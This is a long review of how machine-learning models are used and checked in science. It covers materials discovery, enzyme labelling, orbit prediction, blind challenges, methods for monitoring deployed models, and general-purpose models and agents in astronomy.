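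The corrected paper, now titled *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, reports 36 successes from 57 targets, although a summary line in the PubMed Central copy still has the old figures. It counts a synthesis as successful if it produces either an ordered or a partly disordered version of the target, so making a known disordered compound counts as a success. The correction therefore settles the argument about novelty largely in the critics' favour. The paper still supports the useful but much smaller claim that a robot laboratory can often make a compound it has no recipe for.

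A quick search could have raised doubts earlier about whether the A-Lab's reported products were new. *Geographic-style maps with a local novelty distance* describes a program that took seconds to find close matches in the crystal database for all 43 products, including two made with human help.

The problem recurred with MatterGen, Microsoft's model for generating crystal structures. As a demonstration, chemists made one of the compounds it generated, a tantalum–chromium oxide. Juelsholt reports in *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions* that the compound was not new and was already in the model's training data. MatterGen's developers had included a check for disordered matches, according to the review *Atomistic Modeling of Chemical Disorder in Materials* (2026), so such checks can fail too.

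Searches that continue into the laboratory yield far fewer new crystals. Dairaghi describes a 2024 project that used a model to screen three-element oxides, chose six to make, and reported one new crystal. Another group found two in 2025.

### Functions for unknown enzymes

In 2023 Gi Bae Kim and colleagues published a model that predicts what an enzyme does from its amino acid sequence. They trained it on 22 million enzymes, then applied it to about 450 proteins of unknown function from the bacterium *E. coli* and tested three of the predictions in the laboratory.

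Even if the team had picked the three tests at random and the model got them all right, its true accuracy could plausibly be as low as 37%, because a model with that accuracy would get all three right about 5% of the time ($0.37^3 \approx 0.05$).

Valérie de Crécy-Lagard, a microbiologist, recognised one of the three. The model had predicted that a protein called YciO has the same function as another protein, TsaC, and the test-tube experiment had detected the expected activity. But *E. coli* dies without TsaC even when it has YciO, so YciO can't be performing that function in the cell. Its measured activity was also more than 10,000 times weaker than TsaC's. A protein may weakly carry out a reaction in a test tube even if that isn't its function in the cell.

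De Crécy-Lagard and colleagues published a reanalysis of the other predictions in 2025. Thomas (2026), in *Risks and Limitations of AI in the Life Sciences*, summarises the result as hundreds of errors, of several kinds:

- UniProt, a public protein database, already listed 135 of the supposedly novel results. These labels may well be right, but they added nothing.
- Some labels were biologically implausible. One protein supposedly made mycothiol, a substance that *E. coli* does not produce.
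- The model gave 12 different proteins the same very specific function. One cell is unlikely to need so many enzymes for one narrow job.

A classifier of this kind can choose only among the functions in its training data. It may therefore give a protein with a truly unknown function the label of its closest relative, even though related proteins often evolve different functions. The held-out test data could not show this error, because every enzyme in them had a known function.

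Correcting the record was slow. Thomas reports that de Crécy-Lagard contacted the original team and the journal, and that several journals rejected the reanalysis before one published it. In the meantime, other researchers can copy wrong labels into databases, where they become training data for later models.

### Orbits without gravity

In 2025 Keyon Vafa and colleagues tested whether a network that predicts planetary orbits has learned the law behind them. They trained a transformer, the type of network used in chatbots, on orbits from ten million simulated solar systems. Its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' next positions.

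The team then trained the same network further to predict the gravitational force on each planet. According to Newton, this depends only on the two masses and the distance between them:

$$F = \frac{G\,m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

The predicted forces were inaccurate. When the team used software to search for a simple formula that fitted them, the formula it found made no physical sense and changed depending on which solar systems were sampled.

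The orbits did contain the information. Coveney and Highfield, in *AI needs physics more than physics needs AI*, point out that the network could have found the law from the second derivative of the positions, which is the acceleration. For a circular orbit of radius $r$ and period $T$, the acceleration is

$$a = \frac{4\pi^2 r}{T^2}$$

Jupiter is 5.2 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, and takes 11.86 years to orbit it. Its acceleration is therefore $5.2/11.86^2$, or 1/27, of the Earth's. Since $5.2^2$ is also 27, acceleration falls with the square of the distance, consistent with Newton's law of gravitation.

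A network can predict the next position without any of this, by learning how orbits of different shapes usually continue. *AI for Scientific Discovery is a Social Problem* (Channing and Ghosh, 2025) cites the experiment as evidence that a model can be accurate without helping scientists understand anything.

Many tasks need only a prediction. Ptolemy's system of circles upon circles gave astronomers usable planetary positions for more than a thousand years, and a hurricane forecaster mainly wants to know where the storm will go. A model's failure to learn the underlying law matters when someone uses the model to answer a different question, such as what force acts on a spacecraft, or applies it under conditions absent from its training data.

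The experiment is also weak evidence about what networks can do in general. In 2022 Pablo Lemos and colleagues trained a different kind of network on 30 years of observed motions of the Sun, planets and large moons, and recovered Newton's formula from it. They had helped the network a great deal by building in Newton's laws of motion and the assumption that physics is the same in every direction. Coveney and Highfield conclude that foundation models cannot yet get from good predictions to meaningful models of the world, which is more than an experiment like Vafa's can establish.

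### Illusions of understanding

The anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist M. J. Crockett argued in Nature in 2024 that such mistakes could affect science as a whole. They build on research showing that people tend to confuse their own understanding with that of others around them. If a trusted AI system seems to have the answer, scientists may feel that they know it too.

Messeri and Crockett describe three resulting illusions. Scientists may believe they can explain something when they can only predict it, as someone might with the orbit network. They may believe they are exploring every possible hypothesis when they are exploring only those that suit the tool. GNoME's list, for example, looks like a survey of all possible crystals but includes only ordered ones. Scientists may also treat a model as neutral, although it reflects the choices of the people who built it and collected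 its data.

The larger worry is what Messeri and Crockett call a monoculture, like a farm that grows a single crop. If most scientists choose questions and methods that suit AI, a flaw in those methods will affect them all, and fewer will be working in ways that could expose it. Science might then "produce more but understand less".

Messeri and Crockett argue that these illusions are a risk, but they did not measure how many scientists have them. Much of their argument would apply to any powerful tool, including statistical software that researchers use without knowing the mathematics. The chemists and microbiologists who corrected the claims above clearly did not have these illusions. But each relied on years of laboratory experience, which fewer people will have if funding and careers move towards modelling.

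### More citations, fewer topics

In a study published in Nature in January 2026, Qianyue Hao, Fengli Xu, Yong Li and James Evans looked for this kind of narrowing in 41.3 million natural-science papers. They used a language model to identify, from titles and abstracts, which papers used AI. When checked against experts' labels, the model scored 0.875 on a measure that combines purity and completeness.

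Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who did not, received 4.84 times as many citations, and became leaders of research projects 1.37 years earlier. To compare topics, the team used another model to map the papers in a mathematical space, with similar papers close together. AI papers covered 4.63% less of this space than the same number of other papers. Papers that cited the same AI paper were 22% less likely to engage with one another, which the team takes as a sign that AI work leads to less follow-up discussion.

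The career figures are correlations. Scientists who already had large teams, more money or better data may have been quicker to adopt AI, and would probably have published more even without it. Identifying the AI papers is also difficult because they make up less than 1% of the total. Even a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would add about 41,000 papers to a group of roughly 310,000.

The paper's abstract says that AI adoption "shrinks" the range of topics studied, which is stronger than the comparison allows. The comparison shows that AI papers are slightly more concentrated in topic than other papers. That might be because AI draws scientists towards subjects with plenty of data, or because AI is so far useful only in those subjects. Adding a concentrated group of papers to the literature doesn't reduce its overall range unless scientists also abandon other topics. A better test would be to follow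 the same scientists before and after they adopted AI, alongside similar scientists who did not.

### The case for optimism

AlphaFold may instead have drawn scientists towards less familiar proteins. In 2025 Google DeepMind described an analysis by the Innovation Growth Lab, a research group, which found that users of AlphaFold 2 submitted over 40% more new experimental protein structures, and that these were more likely to differ from known ones. This is a correlation too, and keen structural biologists were probably among the first to use AlphaFold. But it is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI always draws scientists towards familiar topics.

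Cheap predictions can also be useful even if many are wrong, as long as someone tests them before calling them discoveries. Dairaghi reports that simulating one crystal often takes days, while the 2024 oxide search cost about $2.50 in electricity per compound identified.

Robots can also help with the testing. Chemists rarely publish failed reactions, so models have few to learn from, but an automated laboratory can record every attempt. *The Precursor Genome* describes a newer dataset from the A-Lab of 1,035 reactions between pairs of ingredients, with the measured temperatures and weights for each reaction. The dataset covers 46 ingredients, which can form exactly 1,035 different pairs.

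## What does it take to keep a model in reliable use?

A model's accuracy can change after release, when an instrument ages or someone upgrades another program in the pipeline. Scientists can detect this in several ways, but each misses some kinds of error. All of these methods need people, computers and money for as long as the model is in use.

### Tests with hidden answers

A blind challenge prevents several of the errors that inflate published scores. Entrants can't tune a model to answers that nobody has published, and they can't hide a bad result. In CASP, the contest where AlphaFold 2 did so well in 2020, laboratories that are about to solve a protein's structure send the organisers its sequence and keep the structure out of papers and conference material until the entries are in. Independent assessors then compare the entries with the experimental structures (CASP, 2026). They may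 not compete in the parts they judge.

*Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2024 round, in which 110 groups made more than 128,000 submissions for 101 targets. For RNA, the best learned methods did no better than traditional ones, and almost all predictions were poor unless a related structure was already known. This contradicted claims that deep learning had solved RNA structure.

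Such a contest can give only a rough estimate of a group's success rate when it has few test cases. The group that best predicted how antibodies bind to their targets succeeded on five of eight cases and did poorly on the other three, which is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 24% to 91%.

The targets also change from round to round. Predictions of protein complexes improved between 2022 and 2024, but part of the gain may have come from easier targets. For 2026, CASP's organisers wanted harder targets and told laboratories that a structure AlphaFold 3 can model well is probably not challenging enough. A low average score in that round would therefore be a poor guide to accuracy on typical proteins.

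The 2026 results came out at the end of November. *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* (Mao and Yang, 2026) reports that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin ranked first in several categories, including single proteins and immune complexes. A first place doesn't show whether the predictions were accurate enough for drug design. In 2024, for example, AlphaFold 3's median error in placing drug-like molecules was just over 1 Å. Specialists usually count anything within 2.5 Å as a success, but Kryshtafovych and colleagues think 1 Å is a more realistic limit for chemists. About half of the predictions missed it.

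### Reference samples

Genome in a Bottle has published the genetic variants of a few people whose DNA laboratories can obtain, so geneticists can repeat a test at any time. After changing a machine or a program, a laboratory can sequence the same DNA again and see whether the error rate has risen. A contest held every few years would miss such a change.

Public answers become less useful for comparing models once developers have trained on them. In a 2020 contest on precisionFDA, a US Food and Drug Administration platform, entrants received DNA reads from a child and both parents. Genome in a Bottle withheld its new answers for the parents until entries closed. DeepVariant had the best overall accuracy in three of the four instrument categories, according to Carroll and Chang. Time was short, so the DeepVariant team trained its entry only on data similar to the contest's. The team trained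 its later public version on a wider range of data, and that version was more accurate.

A reference sample can't reveal errors in regions it leaves out, but its maintainers can add more regions. When Genome in a Bottle added some difficult regions in 2020, training on them cut DeepVariant's errors on short reads by 11%.

### Planted signals

Astronomers and physicists often have no reference sample, so they add artificial signals to real data and count how many the model finds. If it finds $k$ of $m$ planted signals, then

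$$\text{completeness} \approx \frac{k}{m} \qquad \text{real objects} \approx \frac{\text{real objects found}}{k/m}$$

Suppose a model finds 400 real supernovae and 800 of 1,000 planted ones. Its completeness is about 80%, so the data probably contained about 500 real supernovae.

Researchers can plant thousands of examples of something that occurs once in a million images, so this method is particularly useful for rare objects. But the planted signals need to match the real ones. If a model finds 95% of bright supernovae and 40% of faint ones, an equal mix of planted signals gives a completeness of about 68%, but if 90% of real supernovae are faint, the true figure is about 46%.

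The method also doesn't test a model on kinds of object that nobody thought to plant. Rubin's first reliability network did well on artificial stars but missed nearly all the variable stars. Planted signals don't measure purity either, because false alarms come from the real data around them.

Planted signals can test people as well as software. In September 2010, a few members of the LIGO and Virgo collaborations secretly made their detectors register a fake gravitational wave. The analysts found it and had prepared a paper before they learned in March 2011 that it was artificial.

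### Running the old and new systems together

Replacing a model is safer if the old one keeps running for a while. The European centre gave users about four weeks of test forecasts before it switched to a new version of its learned weather ensemble on 12 May 2026 (ECMWF, 2026). It changed its physics-based model on the same day, so neither version of the ensemble had to run on starting states it wasn't trained for.

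Running two systems on the same data also saves work, because people need to check only the cases where the results differ. If two earthquake pickers process 100,000 recordings and disagree on 2,000, checking those 2,000 is enough to show which picker is more accurate, because the other 98,000 affect both scores equally.

Comparing two systems can't detect errors that both make. Two seismic pickers trained on the same faulty labels will often miss the same earthquakes, and two weather models that start from the same wrong state may both miss a storm.

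Keeping an older system running also costs money. Aubourg and colleagues recommend simpler or slower "shadow" versions of important analyses where feasible. They warn that some future analyses will need so much data and computing that it will be impossible to check them independently without machine learning.

### Checking what the model rejected

To estimate what a model misses, people can inspect a random sample of the items it rejects, much as Euclid's volunteers did with images chosen regardless of score. If a share $p$ of the rejected items are real, the chance that a sample of $n$ contains none of them is

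$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-np}$$

This chance falls to 5% when $np = \ln 20$, which is almost exactly 3. If the sample contains no real items, the 95% upper limit on $p$ is therefore

$$p \le \frac{3}{n}$$

If people inspect 3,000 rejected items and find nothing real, they can be 95% confident that at most 0.1% of all rejected items are real. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the limit is 3 divided by the number of items inspected. If the inspection finds one real item, the 3 becomes 4.7 and the limit rises to 0.16%.

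Even if at most 0.1% of the rejected items are real, a model could have missed more than half of the real objects. For example, if it finds 900 real objects and rejects a million items, it could have missed up to 1,000. To show that it found at least 90% of the real objects, people have to rule out more than 100 misses, or 0.01% of the rejected items, which takes 30,000 inspections.

The table gives the sample size needed to show a completeness of at least 90% when a model rejects a million items and the inspectors find no misses.

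| Real objects the model found | Misses allowed | Rejected items to inspect |
|---|---|---|
| 90,000 | 10,000 | 300 |
| 9,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 900 | 100 | 30,000 |
| 90 | 10 | about 260,000 |

(The last figure is below the 300,000 that the rule of three gives, because the sample is a large part of the whole.)

Inspectors can save effort by sampling more heavily just below the model's threshold and weighting the results to correct for the uneven sampling. This helps only if most misses score near the threshold, but an unfamiliar kind of object may score close to zero.

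Inspectors can also miss real objects. If they recognise only 80% of them, an upper limit of 0.1% on the share of real objects among rejected items becomes 0.125%. The sample also has to be recent. A team that inspects ten rejected items a day needs 300 days to build a sample of 3,000, and a fault that began a week ago would affect only 70 of those items.

### Reporting checklists

Other scientists can judge these checks only if a paper describes them. AI Snake Oil's *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science* presents a 32-item list for researchers, referees and journals. Nineteen researchers from computer science, medicine, the social sciences and other fields agreed on it. The list covers mistakes in the analysis, such as data leakage, and mistakes in interpreting the results. The article's example of leakage is a study that claimed to predict hit songs with 97% accuracy.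 For interpretation, it cites a review that found papers on clinical prediction models often called a model fit for use without evidence that it worked outside the original test conditions.

There is little evidence on whether REFORMS has changed what researchers do, and the evidence on older checklists in medicine and biology is mixed. A 2012 Cochrane review found that journals endorsing CONSORT, a checklist for clinical trials, published more complete reports on 25 of 27 measures. Only five of the differences were statistically significant, though, and those journals may have been more careful anyway. In a better-designed study from 2019, the journal PLOS ONE asked for a completed checklist with each of a randomly chosen half of 1,689 papers on animal research. No paper in either group followed the guidelines in full. Asking for a checklist probably achieves little unless editors check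 the answers. AI Snake Oil also calls a checklist "far from enough".

Even an accurate checklist can miss a serious fault. Zhan, Yu and Jia point out that such documents usually record how researchers processed their data, but not the other reasonable ways they could have done it. In the retracted cancer microbiome paper, the researchers could have described their adjustment of the counts correctly without noticing that it marked each type of tumour.

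### Labels, versions and computing

A model in daily use needs new labels, because old ones may not cover what a new instrument detects. For Rubin's classifiers, many will come from 4MOST, an instrument in Chile that should take spectra of about 30,000 transients. Aubourg and colleagues expect these spectra to let astronomers check classifications as the survey runs. As with redshifts, the spectra will probably favour brighter objects.

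Scientists also need to know which version of a model produced each result. In July 2026 Rubin replaced a reliability network that scored faint detections too low with one that had less of this bias. An astronomer counting faint transients each month could see a rise that July even if nothing in the sky had changed. Aubourg and colleagues recommend giving every trained model a version number and a record of its training data, purpose and known faults. They also recommend using software to repeat a standard set of tests whenever the code changes and to monitor deployed models for gradual changes in behaviour.

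Computing needs rise as data accumulate. Rubin expects its main data processing to take about 50 million core-hours in the first year, equivalent to roughly 5,700 processor cores running non-stop, and about ten times as much in the tenth. Aubourg and colleagues use these figures as a rough guide to the computing needed to train one large model on the whole survey. They add that failed and abandoned training runs often use far more computing than the final model, so the figure given in a published paper can be much too low.

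### What one large project lacks

Aubourg and colleagues wrote their review for the Dark Energy Science Collaboration, an international group that will use Rubin's data to study the expansion of the universe. The collaboration already uses machine learning in most of its work, and has realistic simulations and a shared system for testing redshift methods. But its working groups repeatedly face the same problems, such as unreliable error bars and training data that don't match real observations. The review calls for a permanent way to share solutions, common software, and guidelines on testing. It adds that Rubin's data system was not designed mainly for machine learning on this scale.

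Staff may be harder to provide than software. The collaboration needs people who understand both cosmology and machine learning. The review warns that young researchers may learn to run the tools without understanding the statistics and physics behind them. It suggests that each student work with a mentor to "open the box" at least once, for instance by reproducing a result from scratch.

The review makes 15 recommendations but doesn't rank them, and it leaves a full estimate of computing needs to later work. It is more useful as a list of what is missing than as a guide to what a project should fund first.

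### Public money and company licences

Blind challenges are cheap compared with the experiments they rely on. NIH's *Center for Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP)* (2024) records an award of $638,990 for that year, under a grant that ran until 31 May 2025. CASP went ahead in 2026. It also depends on laboratories that can afford to solve new structures, and 56 research groups contributed targets in 2024.

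Public experiments also supply the training data. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think RNA predictions are poor mainly because so few RNA structures are known. In 2024, the public archive released only 116 structures that contained RNA alone. For this problem, funding more experiments may help more than funding larger models. The same researchers expect faster progress on drug binding, where the OpenBind project aims to produce 500,000 experimental structures in five years. Learned weather models also depend on public observations.

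Companies control some of the most useful models. Most methods in the 2024 CASP round used some version of AlphaFold. Google DeepMind published AlphaFold 3 in May 2024 but didn't release its code until that November. Academics could apply for the trained weights, but only for non-commercial use. The terms also barred users from training similar structure-prediction models on AlphaFold 3's output.

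That last condition prevents researchers from using AlphaFold 3's predictions to build an open competitor through self-training, a promising way to make up for scarce data. In self-training, researchers run an existing model on many sequences, add its most confident predictions to the training data, and train again. The terms would also require a university team to replace AlphaFold 3 in its pipeline before a company could use the pipeline commercially.

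According to Understanding AI's *An unlikely ally for open-source protein-folding models*, after an earlier version of AlphaFold won the CASP protein-structure prediction contest in 2018, the biologist Mohammed AlQuraishi described academics' fear that company laboratories would leave them "mere breadcrumbs". Researchers have since built alternatives, including Boltz-1, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which came out in November 2024 under a licence that allows commercial use. OpenFold3's developers are working with drug companies to train their model on the companies' own structures, which will stay private. Outsiders would then be unable to check whether a test structure resembles one used in training.

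## Are general-purpose AI systems replacing specialised models?

Every specialised model needs its own labels, training and upkeep. Scientists could avoid much of that work if a general-purpose system could do the same job from written instructions. Discussions often conflate three developments: general-purpose models that do a scientific task themselves, foundation models trained on scientific data, and AI agents that plan steps and use software tools to carry them out. Only general-purpose models are a direct alternative to specialised ones. Scientific foundation models are a new way to build specialised models, and agents mostly write the code for specialised models or run them.

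### Fifteen examples instead of a training set

In *Textual interpretation of transient image classifications from large language models*, Stoppa, Bulmus and colleagues (2025) tested whether Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro could separate real detections from artefacts in three telescope surveys. For each survey, they put written instructions and 15 examples in the prompt, without changing Gemini's weights. Each example had a new image, a reference image and the difference between them, with an astronomer's label and description. They then tested Gemini on about 7,200 labelled candidates.

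| Measure | Pan-STARRS | MeerLICHT | ATLAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 94.1% | 93.4% | 91.9% |
| Purity | 95.4% | 87.7% | 88.5% |
| Completeness | 93.1% | 98.7% | 94.5% |

On MeerLICHT, using only three examples lowered accuracy by about 7 percentage points, but using 12 lowered it by just half a point.

Stoppa and colleagues say that trained networks commonly exceed 98% accuracy, but they take that figure from other papers and did not run a trained network on the same images. If the figure is roughly right, Gemini, which averaged 93%, makes more than three times as many mistakes as a trained network. About half of the ATLAS test images were real detections, far more than in a live survey. The three ATLAS figures imply that Gemini classified about 10% of artefacts as real. With ten artefacts for every real source, about half of the detections it classified as real would be false.

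Gemini's advantage is that it needs few labels, whereas trained networks usually need a new labelled set for each survey. *Interpretable Human-Label-Free Deep Learning for Real-Bogus Classification with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) notes that a network trained for one telescope may not work on another. For a new survey with no labels, a model that is right 93% of the time could be very useful.

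The team also asked Gemini to rate its own explanations, and it was often wrong when it gave a low rating. Adding a few of these difficult cases to the prompt raised accuracy on MeerLICHT from 93.4% to 96.7%. The added examples came from the dataset used for the test, so some of that gain may not carry over to new images.

Six months later, the team repeated the MeerLICHT test with new sets of examples and got 96.2%. Google had updated the model without changing its name. The update probably helped, but it also means nobody can exactly reproduce the original result.

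### More difficult classifications

General-purpose models do worse when they have to identify what a source is. *AstroAlertBench* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 model set-ups on 1,500 alerts, divided equally among five classes, from the Zwicky Transient Facility, a sky survey in California. The best, Claude Opus 4.7 with extended reasoning, classified 60.6% correctly, compared with 20% for guessing. Every set-up recognised fewer than 8% of the active galactic nuclei and mostly called them variable stars.

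The labels came from a trained network at the broker ALeRCE, and the test used only alerts on which that network was confident. The test therefore can't show whether a general-purpose model is better than the network. On a small subset, human experts agreed with the labels only 31% of the time, so a single alert may not contain enough information for a person to tell the classes apart.

Ren, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *A systematic evaluation of vision-language models for observational astronomical reasoning tasks*, tested six models on five kinds of astronomical data. The best model scored 61% at classifying objects by changes in their brightness when given a graph, and 75% when given the same measurements as a table. Specialised models have reached 94–100% on similar classes, though they were trained for the task and tested on different data. The gap was smaller for images of radio galaxies,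 at 85% against 91%. Companies have since released stronger models than any in these studies, so the current gaps may be narrower.

### Seven million alerts a night

Speed would be a problem for Rubin even if accuracy were not. Seven million alerts over a ten-hour night is about 194 a second. In the test by Chen and colleagues, the fastest set-up processed 16 alerts at a time and averaged 0.62 seconds per alert, so each request took about 10 seconds. The most accurate one processed two at a time, and each request took about 14 seconds. The number of requests that must run at once is the arrival rate multiplied by the time each takes:

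$$194 \times 9.9 \approx 1{,}900 \qquad\qquad 194 \times 14.4 \approx 2{,}800$$

The most accurate set-up wrote an average of 806 tokens (words or parts of words) per alert. Rubin's own network discards most of the artefacts, but that still leaves seven million alerts a night, for which the set-up would write 5.6 billion tokens. Each dollar charged per million output tokens would add about $5,600 to the nightly bill, before any charge for reading the images and instructions. A small trained network, by contrast, takes milliseconds per image on a graphics processor.

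Stoppa and colleagues suggest using a fast network first and sending only interesting or ambiguous cases to the large model. If one alert in a thousand were sent on, the large model would receive 7,000 a night, and running three requests at a time would be enough to process them.

### Can astronomers trust the explanations?

A trained network usually gives only a score, whereas Gemini also described the image. Twelve astronomers rated 200 of these descriptions above 4 out of 5 on average, which shows that the text matched the images. Space Daily's *Researchers from Oxford, Google Cloud and Radboud University gave Gemini just 15* (2026) points out that the explanation is itself generated text. The ratings therefore can't show that Gemini reached its answer for the reasons it gave.

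A model can also give a correct answer with a bad explanation. Ren and colleagues had an astronomer check a sample of correct answers about galaxy spectra, and an average of 26% had physically invalid reasoning, such as a misidentified emission line. Models' ratings of their own reasoning do not reliably reveal errors either. In the alert test, 11 of the 13 set-ups rated their reasoning at least 4 out of 5 for over 90% of alerts, although none classified more than 61% correctly.

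### Foundation models trained on scientific data

A foundation model for astronomy learns from a large collection of images, spectra and other measurements, often by predicting parts of the data that the training procedure has hidden. This needs few labels or none. The result is an encoder, a network that turns each galaxy's data into a list of numbers, $z$. To adapt it to a task, researchers can leave the encoder unchanged and train a small extra part, called a head, on labelled examples. In the simplest case the head is a weighted sum:

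$$\hat{y} = w_1 z_1 + w_2 z_2 + \dots + w_k z_k + b$$

If the list has 1,000 numbers, researchers only have to fit 1,001 values to the labels, compared with millions for a typical network trained from scratch. With more labels, they can also adjust the encoder's own weights, which is called fine-tuning.

Pretraining helps most when labels are scarce. *AION-1* (2025) reports that, with 100 to 1,000 labelled galaxies, a small head on a fixed pretrained encoder explained about half of the variation in galaxies' physical properties and classified their shapes with at least 80% accuracy. Networks trained from scratch on the same labels explained almost none of the variation, stayed below 70% on shapes, and needed roughly ten times as many labels to come close. The developers ran this comparison themselves, and a large network trained from scratch on a few hundred examples is a weak baseline. A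 random forest using each galaxy's colours would be a stronger one.

In real use, the Euclid lens search got its best results from Zoobot, an adapted foundation model. In gene perturbation, however, simpler methods have often outperformed foundation models. Ren and colleagues note that astronomy's foundation models remain tied to particular telescopes, so they may still need new training for a new instrument.

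Biases are harder to trace in an adapted model because they can enter during pretraining or adaptation. A researcher who trains a network from scratch can inspect and change the labelled examples, but one who downloads an encoder may not know which of its millions of training images caused a fault. If an encoder doesn't fully separate the effects of dust and distance, for example, a redshift model and a star-formation model built on it could both be wrong for dusty galaxies, and astronomers might mistake the matching errors for a real relationship. Researchers can still measure the size of a bias with a representative labelled sample, even if they can't find its cause.

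Aubourg and colleagues, in their review for Rubin's dark-energy researchers, place foundation models and agents under emerging techniques, separately from the machine learning that the collaboration already uses. They think both could reshape its work, on condition that rigorous evaluation and governance come with them. (François Lanusse, who helped plan the review, is also one of AION-1's developers.)

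### Agents that write analysis software

The strongest results for agents come from writing specialised software. Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues (2025), in *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software*, describe Google's Empirical Research Assistance (ERA). A researcher supplies data, a description of the task and a way to score the answer. A language model writes a program, ERA runs and scores it, and the model then rewrites one of the programs made so far. ERA chooses the program $u$ with the highest value of

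$$\text{rank}(u) + \frac{c}{n}\cdot\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+V(u)}$$

where $\text{rank}(u)$ is higher for programs with better scores, $n$ is the number of programs, $V(u)$ counts the program and all versions descended from it, $N$ is the total of these counts, and $c$ is a constant. The second term favours programs with few descendants, so the search can return to a neglected idea when the current best one stops improving.

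One task was to combine single-cell RNA data from different laboratories, removing differences caused by the laboratories while keeping the biological ones. ERA produced 87 methods, and 40 of them beat every published method on a public leaderboard. The table shows where the ideas came from.

| Source of the idea | Methods | Beat the leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Published methods, or no guidance | 11 | 6 |
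| Combinations of two of those | 55 | 29 |
| Ideas from Google's Deep Research tool | 9 | 4 |
| Ideas from Google's AI co-scientist | 12 | 1 |

The best method scored 14% higher than the best published one, partly because it combined two existing techniques.

The checks on ERA were better than those in many of the papers with inflated results. ERA developed its programs on one dataset, and the team scored them on six others with 1.7 million cells in total. Experts read the code and confirmed that nearly all of it followed the requested method. ERA's versions also did better than published methods whose settings the team had tuned. But ERA optimised for the leaderboard's own metrics, so the result doesn't show that biologists would learn more from the combined data.

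The evidence on forecasting COVID-19 hospital admissions is weaker. Over the 2024–25 season, ERA's forecasts had an average error score of 26, compared with 29 for the official US ensemble. The team ran this test afterwards, using data available on 1 May 2025, while the official forecasters had only each week's incomplete figures. Another 14 models beat the ensemble, but over only three weeks of forecasts.

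In *Empirical Research Assistance (ERA)*, Dorfman and Brenner (2026) announced the work's publication in *Nature* in May 2026 and a related prototype for selected testers.

Agents like ERA work best when a computer can score each attempt. Choosing a method without running it is harder. *Astro2Method* (Cowing, 2026) tested whether five language models could pick the better of two machine-learning methods from astronomy papers. They were right about 90% of the time on easy questions but only 59–65% of the time on hard ones, where guessing would give 50%.

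### Agents that operate telescopes

Language-model agents now operate a few real telescopes. *JW-ASTClaw* (2026) describes one installed on a working Chinese solar telescope, with tested rules that take over if the language models fail. The agent's counts and positions of active regions on the Sun closely matched NOAA's reports, but this comparison mainly checks the image analysis, not the agent's decisions about what to observe.

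At China's National Astronomical Observatories, an agent called StarWhisper runs an array of three 30-centimetre telescopes. *AI天文学家来了* (蔡, 2026) reports that the agent found eight candidate supernovae at a very early stage and that two led to further observations, but does not mention any being confirmed. The agent relies on separate specialised models to pick out the candidates and forecast the local weather.

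A contest in October 2026 allowed a more controlled comparison. Wang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Observer Hackathon*, tested programs from 102 teams on simulated surveys that the teams had not seen. The programs had to choose targets and exposure times while coping with bad weather, faults and lost data. Forty-six beat both of the organisers' example programs. The top six programs all used handwritten numerical planners to choose exposures, and language models for longer-term strategy or for reading the observatory's logs. To be eligible for an award, a program had to use language models in at least two stages, so the results don't show whether a program without them would have won.

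The organisers then blocked the language models in the 27 best programs, with one run for each test. When a messy, multilingual log recorded a camera failure, three programs scored about 64,000 to 72,000 points more with a language model than without one, because they correctly reported far more faults. The six leaders still scored 26,000 to 33,000 points without one, because the failure also appeared in the exposures. In two other tests with written notices, the median effect of the language models was close to zero.

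### What specialised models still do

General-purpose models can take over small classification tasks that have no labelled data, and they can help check unclear cases. At the Rubin Observatory's data volumes, a small trained network still has to do the initial filtering. Foundation models remove much of the training from scratch, but each task still needs an output head, labels and its own test. AI agents are taking over work that scientists and programmers used to do, such as comparing methods, tuning code and scheduling observations. This could increase the number of specialised models, because each one takes less work to build.
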